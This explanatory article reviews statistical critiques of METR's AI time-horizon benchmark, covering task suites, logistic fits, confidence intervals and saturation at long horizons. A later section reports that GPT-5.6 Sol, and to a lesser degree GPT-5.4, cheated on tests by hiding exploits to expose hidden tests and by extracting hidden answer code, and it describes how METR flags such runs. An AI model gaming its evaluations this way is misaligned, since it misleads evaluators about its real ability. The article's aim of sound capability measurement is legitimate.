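# Statistical Critiques and Reanalyses of the AI Time Horizon Trend

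## How are the time horizons and their trend calculated?

The time horizon measures how capable an AI model is by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to more than thirty language models. If METR gives a model a 50% time horizon of two hours, it expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The calculation does not include the time the model itself spends on a task. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

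METR's chart of these horizons against the models' release dates rises exponentially, and it has been unusually influential for a benchmark result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that it helped spur advocacy for a slowdown in AI development. They add that, unlike Moore's law, the chart shows a statistical estimate rather than a physical quantity, so others can criticise the estimate and improve on it.

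METR first estimates a time horizon for each model from that model's passes and failures on a fixed suite of tasks. It then fits a trend line through the horizons of successive models and converts the line's slope into a doubling time.

### Tasks and human times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together the first suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Of the suite's 170 tasks, 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems. The remaining 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps of one to 30 seconds. The team wrote these so that the suite could also measure models from before 2023.

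The tasks vary widely in length. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to infer the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a script that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing code for graphics processors. An automatic scorer grades every result, whether from a person or an AI.

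To find the human time of a task, METR hires software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on it. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Because they start without prior knowledge of the project, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

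Several people usually attempt the same task, and METR combines their times with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow attempt therefore raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits a calculation that uses logarithms, because its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the times.

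Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but used only the 286 successful ones to measure how long the tasks take. They fixed the human time for RE-Bench at eight hours and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable timings. The share of tasks with estimated times has since grown. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in METR's later suite use an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts.

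### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR tests agents, each consisting of a model and its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. The evaluators first try the agent on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures, and then run it on the full suite. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task; METR's web page now gives six runs. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, such as the target score set for people in the timed attempts. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and change a run's score where necessary.

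The next step is to draw a success curve for each model, which is its probability of success plotted against human time. METR assumes that this curve has a particular S-shape, the logistic:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent passes, t is the human time of the task and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, is the slope. It sets how quickly the success curve falls as tasks get longer. Some algebra turns the formula into a statement about odds, which may be easier to picture:

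p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

With β = 1, a model has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) on a task four times shorter than its horizon, and a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) on a task four times longer. With β = 0.6, the curve is flatter and the chances are about 70% and 30%.

METR finds h and β by maximum likelihood: it looks for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Alexander Barry, in the METR research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), writes the quantity to maximise as

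Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

The sum runs over all tasks, S is the share of runs that the agent passed on a task, p is the probability that the curve assigns to that task, and w is the task's weight. The calculation treats every model separately, so one model's results have no effect on another's curve. (Until 3 March 2026 the calculation also contained a penalty that made all curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.)

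The weights account for task families, groups of similar tasks on which a model's results tend to rise and fall together. Families in the current suite have between one and 20 members. Without weights, a family of 20 would count 20 times as much as a standalone task, although its results carry much less than 20 tasks' worth of independent information. METR therefore gives each task a weight of (family size)^(−1/2). Each member of a family of 20 gets a weight of about 0.22, and the whole family counts about 4.5 times as much as a standalone task. This is a compromise between weighting every task equally and dividing by the full family size, which would make every family count the same.

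The fitted curve yields a horizon for any probability, not only for 50%. Solving the formula for t gives the p-horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is a quarter. In January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (TH1.1, before the correction of 3 March 2026). If the model's β were 1, its 80% horizon would be a quarter of that, or 80 minutes. If its β were 0.6, the exponent 1/β would be 1.67, and a quarter raised to that power is about a tenth, so the 80% horizon would be about 32 minutes. A lower β flattens the curve, so it also lengthens the 20% horizon, which would be about 21 hours with β = 1 and about 54 hours with β = 0.6, longer than any task in the suite.

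In TH1.0, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.77 and 1. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and METR (2026) warns in a January note on the limitations of time horizons that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit success rates on short and long tasks separately. A model that gets better at the long tasks it rarely passes can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens its whole curve.

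A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, including tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes (TH1.0). On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

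The logistic curve comes from item response theory, a statistical approach to testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR's one departure from the theory is to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, instead of inferring it from the models' results. This lets METR express a model's ability in minutes and hours, and many of its critics question this choice.

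### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage needs only two facts about each model, its horizon and its release date. Kwa and colleagues took 12 frontier models, meaning models whose horizon was the highest measured when they came out, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log h = a + b × (release date)

The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Equal steps up a logarithmic scale multiply the horizon by equal factors, so a straight line means exponential growth. The doubling time is log 2 / b, where b is the slope of the line. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no role in fitting the success curves, so the first stage does not build any growth into the horizons.

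The estimated doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 207 days, or about seven months. The team measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data. They drew 10,000 resamples, choosing first task families, then tasks within families, then runs within tasks, and got a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time of the 80% horizon was almost the same, at 204 days.

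A rough hand calculation comes close to the fitted trend. In TH1.0, GPT-2 (February 2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of about 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in about 2,250 days, which is one doubling every 193 days. The line fitted to all 12 models gives a slightly longer doubling time.

The doubling time matters because people extrapolate from it. Kwa and colleagues estimated, by naively extending the trend, that the horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching 167 hours from o3's 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings. That would take about three years and eight months at 207 days per doubling, or about 19 months at 89 days, the shortest doubling time METR has since reported.

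### The second suite and the November 2026 update

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite by adding 73 tasks, all from HCAST. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). The new suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, and 31 take eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1.0. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and found that this changed the horizons much less than the new tasks did. It then recalculated the doubling time from three starting dates. All of these figures precede the correction of 3 March 2026. The last column converts the TH1.1 doubling times into growth per year.

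| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1.0 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row of the TH1.1 column combines horizons from both suites, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new one. It joined their TH1.0 horizons, which rest largely on the very short tasks, to the TH1.1 horizons of later models. The other two rows show faster growth under TH1.1 because the new suite lowered horizons at the early end of the trend line and raised them at the late end. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts that the suite now measures a slightly different quantity.

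METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve too many of its tasks for it to separate them well. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added no further models by early September. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release that month, it tested capabilities on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

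METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an updated horizon chart with two kinds of new task: some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement, and when they designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Horizons from these tasks do not simply extend the older series, because a horizon depends on the task suite used to measure it. GPT-4's figures, for example, fell between TH1.0 and TH1.1.

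The main critiques predate this update and concern TH1.0 and TH1.1, for which METR has released data and code. They include Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot*, critiques by Gregory Lewis, Witkin, Moss and Gus Hamilton, and METR's own research notes by Thomas Kwa and Alexander Barry. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Like Barry, they compared rival curves by cross-validation, which tests how well a curve predicts data that weren't used to fit it.

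## How precisely is one model's time horizon known?

METR knows a single model's horizon only roughly, often to within a factor of two in each direction. When it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, it put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (TH1.0), with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, wrote in his January 2026 METR note on limitations that he had "no idea" whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimates are imprecise mainly because few tasks in the suite are close in length to any one model's horizon.

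### Few tasks near the horizon

Shashwat Goel raised this objection in *How to game the METR plot* in December 2025. During that year the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, and TH1.0 has only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. Goel mostly criticizes the chart's readers, who used it to judge when artificial general intelligence will arrive, how China compares with the United States and how good each new model is. One of the METR paper's authors replied under the post that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their own list of reasons people overrate time horizons.

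The rest of the suite adds less precision than its size suggests. In a logistic fit, the information a task provides about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing the task. This is 0.25 for a task at the horizon and about 0.02 for a task the model passes 98% of the time. About 13 of these easy tasks provide as much information as one task at the horizon, so the 66 very short tasks add little precision to the estimate of a 2025 model's horizon.

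Success curves are also fairly flat, so an error in the measured success rate causes a larger error in the horizon. With a slope β of 0.8, a model that passes half the tasks of one length passes about 36% of tasks twice as long. An error of 13 or 14 percentage points in the success rate therefore shifts the horizon by a factor of two. If a model's true success rate is 50% on 14 unrelated tasks, each scored pass or fail, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.25/14), or about 13 points. A horizon estimated from those 14 tasks alone would be off by more than a factor of two about one time in three. METR's estimate is more precise because its fit also uses shorter and longer tasks.

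Goel's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 59 minutes (TH1.0). It succeeded on about 60% (±15 points) of one-to-two-hour tasks, which would suggest a horizon above one hour. But it succeeded on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowers the fitted curve. The curve falls below the 95% confidence intervals of the measured success rates for both 30-to-60-minute tasks and one-to-two-hour tasks.

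The two-to-four-hour band has only six tasks. Most come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. Goel suspects that Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous, but offers no direct evidence. Chance could also explain part of the result, since a model with a 30% chance of success on each of six unrelated tasks would fail all six about 12% of the time. One proposal in the discussion under the post was to define the horizon as the start of the first band in which success drops below 50%. On the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would then be two hours, about double METR's figure.

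### How METR computes the interval

METR's hierarchical bootstrap, which gives the interval for the doubling time, also gives one for each model's horizon. For one model on TH1.1, it works like this:

1. Draw 79 task families at random from the suite's 79, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up several times, and on average about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way, as many as the family has.
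3. For each drawn task, draw runs in the same way from the six or eight that the agent made.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the success curve again and record the horizon.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over thousands of repetitions. Kwa estimates that reproducing all of METR's results takes about 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for the bootstrap.

Drawing families first means that related tasks enter or leave a resample together. If METR resampled all 228 tasks as though they were unrelated, the intervals would be too narrow.

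The interval estimates how much the horizon would change if METR had drawn a different set of tasks from the same source. Kwa explains that the lower limit for Opus 4.5 is 1 hour 49 minutes because 2.5% of random draws have tasks hard enough to put the horizon below that. The interval does not include uncertainty from errors in the human times or from the choice of curve, which later sections discuss. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. He found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the results inside the existing intervals, which he says are very wide.

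In January 2026 METR published horizons and intervals for seven models on both suites. The table gives them in minutes, and its TH1.1 figures predate the correction of 3 March 2026.

| Model | TH1.0 horizon (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
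| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |

Some TH1.0 figures differ slightly from METR's earlier ones. For example, o3 was at about 110 minutes in its paper, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was originally 1,225 minutes.

The larger task suite narrowed the interval most for models with the longest horizons. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times, mainly because of the added tasks of eight hours or longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval hardly changed, and its upper limit is still more than three times its lower limit.

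Part of this precision comes from assuming a logistic curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* tested this with a method that drops the assumption. For each length of time a task might take a human (one minute, two minutes and so on), it estimates the model's success rate by fitting a straight line to the results on tasks of similar length. The model's 95% confidence set for the horizon contains every length at which the data cannot rule out a 50% success rate. The method gives no single best estimate, so the commenter plotted the middle of each set.

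The resulting sets were somewhat wider than METR's intervals. The commenter attributes this to the logistic curve, which uses tasks far from the horizon to help locate it, while the local method uses only nearby tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the trend over time looked much the same, even where individual horizons changed by 75% to 150%. This was a forum comment with a chart, so it deserves less weight than a full analysis, but it suggests that the logistic curve makes METR's intervals only a little too narrow and that Goel's concern applies more to individual estimates than to the long-run trend.

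### Why more runs add little

METR runs each model six times on each of 228 tasks, which gives more than a thousand results per model. These carry less information than the same number of independent results would, because runs of the same model on the same task usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often a model's runs on a task all passed or all failed. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the chances of success that METR's type of curve predicts.

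The 60% is high because most tasks are far from a model's horizon, where the curve predicts nearly certain success or failure. At the horizon, where the curve predicts 50% success, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Yet GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon, and repeating a run on a task where they agree only confirms whether the model can do it.

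Repeated runs on the same task add little information when their results are highly correlated. A standard formula treats n runs with correlation ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.7, chosen here for illustration, six runs count as about 1.3 independent runs, and sixty count as about 1.4. Nguyen and Fithian estimate such a correlation in one of their statistical models, which then gives less weight to tasks with many runs.

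When METR moved from its own testing platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, it tested five models on the TH1.0 tasks under both, which shows roughly how much a horizon moves when the tasks stay the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 to 59 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. The largest changes were for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o, which fell from 9.2 to 6.0. These changes of 5% to 35% include both random variation between runs and any effect of the software, yet they are well inside the confidence intervals. More runs on the same tasks would therefore narrow the intervals only a little, and much less than new tasks would.

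However, Kwa says that making tasks and timing people on them are both so expensive that METR did only the minimum work needed for a robust result. He considers the roughly 170 tasks enough for the original paper, but says the suite's lack of tasks longer than two hours is a growing problem for testing newer models. He estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every length band, with errors in fewer than 1% of them.

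The shortage also makes it hard to tell which statistical method works best for a given model. Nguyen and Fithian compared their curves with a version of METR's, one model at a time, and most of the confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy included zero. The advantage of their curves became clear only when they pooled the results of all 26 models.

### Public tasks and Claude Opus 4.6

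Goel's title refers to the further risk that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on the right kind of task. HCAST supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, and the paper that introduced it describes the topic of each one. Most of those between one and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. A company could commission practice material on the same topics, whether or not it had METR in mind. Goel notes that OpenAI has openly targeted these skills in its Codex models. There are so few tasks in the relevant range that one or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably.

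Barry tested a narrower version of this worry for METR. The statements and solutions of 34 of the 228 TH1.1 tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. These tasks are one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. He refitted every model's success curve using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026). The 80% horizons generally changed more, and for many recent models they fell.

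To find the cause, Barry compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not pass every time:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small language model into a chatbot (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best model size and training length from small experiments (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
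| Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |
| Work out a hidden function, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| A local research question (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |

Almost all of the effect comes from the four RE-Bench tasks, on which the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97%. These are eight-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks in that range, which is also where Opus 4.6's horizon lies. Each also appears to be the only member of its family, which would give it full weight in the fit.

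METR asked Anthropic about these scores, and the company said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Barry adds that these tasks all involve optimising something, and that Opus 4.6 did particularly well on similar tasks in Anthropic's tests. He concludes that the scores are probably genuine and that the case shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

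That conclusion is plausible, but the refit does not resolve Goel's broader worry, because it removes only tasks that a company could have trained on directly. Private tasks on topics that companies train for heavily remain, and Anthropic's answer does not cover those either. A model could do well on them because it has become good at that kind of work, and its horizon would then be accurate for the suite but too long for other software tasks.

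### Are differences between models better known?

METR's main reply to concerns about precision is that comparisons between models are more reliable than any one horizon. Kwa and colleagues argue that errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because every model faces the same tasks, and tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for models. If the two-hour tasks are unusually easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too long. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. They are therefore more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

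How much this helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If the errors in the logarithms of two models' horizons have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). The comparison is therefore more precise than either horizon only if r is above 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models in which tasks they solve. If the errors in the horizons had the same correlation, the standard deviation of a comparison would be about 0.73s, and an error bar of a factor of two would shrink to a factor of about 1.7. The correlation of the errors may well be lower, since models agree partly because they all find long tasks harder, and the success curve already accounts for that. Kwa's January note for METR makes a weaker claim than the paper, describing the error bars for comparisons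 as only "a bit smaller".

The published intervals can't be used to get an interval for the ratio of two models' horizons, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. To get one, METR would have to refit both models on each resample of the tasks and record the ratio each time. Comparing results task by task can reveal differences that are not apparent from separate intervals. METR measured o3's horizon as 94 minutes (49 to 171) on Vivaria and 78 minutes (39 to 150) on Inspect. The intervals overlap almost completely, but a task-by-task test found that o3 scored significantly better on Vivaria.

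The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 is a rough test of METR's claim. If all errors were shared, new tasks would change every horizon by the same proportion, and the ratios between models would stay the same. The horizons of all five 2025 models in the table of intervals rose, but GPT-5's rose 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's only 11%, so the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell from 2.1 to 1.5. On average, the five horizons changed by about 23%, and the ratio between any two of them changed by about 19%. These figures fit Kwa's "a bit smaller" better than the paper's "highly correlated".

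The ratios between horizons were less stable for models of very different ability. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell while those of the later models rose, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon went from 6.6 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 to 16.7 times. A horizon of a few minutes depends mostly on different tasks from a horizon of an hour, so there is less reason to expect their errors to match. This weakens the case for trusting the trend's slope, which depends on comparing early models with late ones.

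The two suites share 155 tasks, about two-thirds of the newer one, so a completely new suite might have moved the ratios more. But METR also corrected or removed faulty tasks, so some of the movement reflects better measurement.

The refit without public tasks is a second test of METR's claim, and its result is evidence against the claim. Dropping those tasks left most horizons within 10% of their old values but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, so its lead over other models shrank by nearly as much as its own horizon. Testing every model on the same tasks does little to protect comparisons between models when one is unusually good at a particular kind of task.

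This uncertainty has little effect on the long-run trend, though it matters more for other questions. The trend from GPT-2 to o3 covers almost 12 doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end changes the doubling time by less than a tenth. Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation for when models will reach a horizon of one month of work, starting from the 39-minute horizon (TH1.0) of OpenAI's o1. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

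For models released a few months apart, the expected difference in time horizon is only about one doubling, which is similar in size to the error in each horizon. After Opus 4.5 came out, a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* compared the model's success rates in each task-length band with the earlier trend. By eye, the model seemed one or two months ahead of that trend, while its fitted horizon implied four and a half. Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

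## How do the estimates behave when a model solves nearly all the tasks?

When a model passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, the fitted curve falls to 50% only near or beyond the length of the longest task. METR can then be fairly confident that the horizon exceeds a certain length, but it has little evidence of by how much. Claude Opus 4.6 reached this range in February 2026, and METR's results for later models are even less certain.

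### Where the suite ends

TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model passes a share p of the tasks that take people t hours, the success curve puts its 50% horizon at

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose β is 0.6 and t is 16 hours. A model that passes half of these tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon is about 31 hours if the model passes 60%, and about 66 hours if it passes 70%. The 66-hour horizon is more than twice the length of the longest task.

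Five tasks are too few to distinguish these cases. If the tasks are unrelated and the model either passes or fails each one, a model with a true success rate of 50% has a 31% chance of passing exactly three of the five. The chance is 35% at a true rate of 60% and 31% at 70%. Three passes are therefore about equally good evidence for all three horizons. By a standard sample-size calculation, distinguishing a 70% success rate from 50% with reasonable reliability would take nearly fifty unrelated tasks of this length.

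METR's fit uses the shorter tasks as well as those five to set the slope of the curve, but the horizon depends heavily on that slope. A model that passes 75% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 24 hours if the slope, β, is 1 and about 50 hours if it is 0.6. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry points out that without any task over 30 hours, the data do not meaningfully constrain the right-hand end of the curve. Opus 4.6 was the model closest to that end when he wrote, and changing the type of curve affected its horizon more than most other models'.

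In one test, Barry relabelled every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task and refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, even though no task in the altered data was longer than that. Barry took this as a sign that the long horizons do not come from badly overestimated human times on the longest tasks. The test also shows that a horizon above the longest task is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

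If a model passed every run of every task, the method would give no finite horizon, because a longer horizon would always make the observed passes more probable. This helps explain why the upper limits of the confidence intervals grow so fast. If each of the five longest tasks were alone in its family, about 6% of METR's bootstrap resamples would contain at most one of them, leaving almost no data on the longest tasks to limit the estimated horizon. Only 2.5% of resamples lie above the upper limit of the interval, so such resamples can largely determine it.

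The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five when it released the suite and had estimated the rest.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026), with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower limit, and the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the intervals "blow up" when a benchmark is nearly saturated, and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

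Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite only weakly limits the upper end of its estimate, which makes the interval lopsided. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

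METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (TH1.1, after the correction). This is at the edge of the range where METR calls its measurements unreliable. The interval's upper limit is lower than that of Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview has the longer estimated horizon. This difference means little because both limits are far longer than the longest task.

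The lower limits are more reliable because the suite has many tasks shorter than 8.5 hours, and a model with a true horizon of two or three hours would fail far more of them than Mythos Preview did. It is reasonable to conclude that Mythos Preview can do much longer tasks from this suite than the models of 2025 could, but TH1.1 can't be used to determine whether its horizon is 16 hours or 50.

### Cheating runs and GPT-5.6 Sol

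When there are few long tasks, decisions about individual runs also affect the estimates more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

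METR normally scores such runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol it also published what happens under two other rules (all TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026):

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

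The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded the runs in which the model cheated, and so had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

Scoring a model's cheating runs as failures assumes that it would never have solved those tasks honestly, which probably makes the horizon too short, while scoring them as successes assumes that it always would have. Leaving them out assumes that cheating has nothing to do with how hard a task is for the model. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability.

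The standard rule is the most sensible of the three if the horizon is meant to describe work that someone could use, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless to an employer. But METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and any cheating that these miss counts as a success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between models may come from the test itself.

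GPT-5.6 Sol's rank depends on the rule for scoring cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, while counting the cheating as success would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

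The same problem had appeared on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, Smith reports a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when exploits count as successes (TH1.1, after the correction). Counting exploits therefore raised the estimate by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

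### What this does to the latest points on the trend

The trend line weights every model's point equally, however wide its interval is. The newest points are the least certain, and they strongly affect the slope because they are at the end of the line.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes (TH1.1, before the correction) and came out a little under a year before Opus 4.6. A 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of roughly 97 days between the two models. The lower limit of Opus 4.6's interval implies about 144 days, and the upper limit about 57. This rough calculation ignores the uncertainty in the earlier model's horizon. It also leaves out all the models in between, so the range for a full trend line would be narrower. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, and concludes that the apparent acceleration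 could be real or a statistical artefact.

The estimate for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound of 16 hours. If METR plots the model at 16 hours and its true horizon is longer, the fitted trend line will be too flat. Statistical methods exist for data that includes such bounds, called censored data, but they also require an assumption about how horizons grow. The TH1.1 chart therefore can't reliably show a speed-up or a slowdown above 16 hours.

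The same limit makes forecasts hard to check. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. But most of her range lies above 16 hours, so TH1.1 could not have shown how accurate the forecast was.

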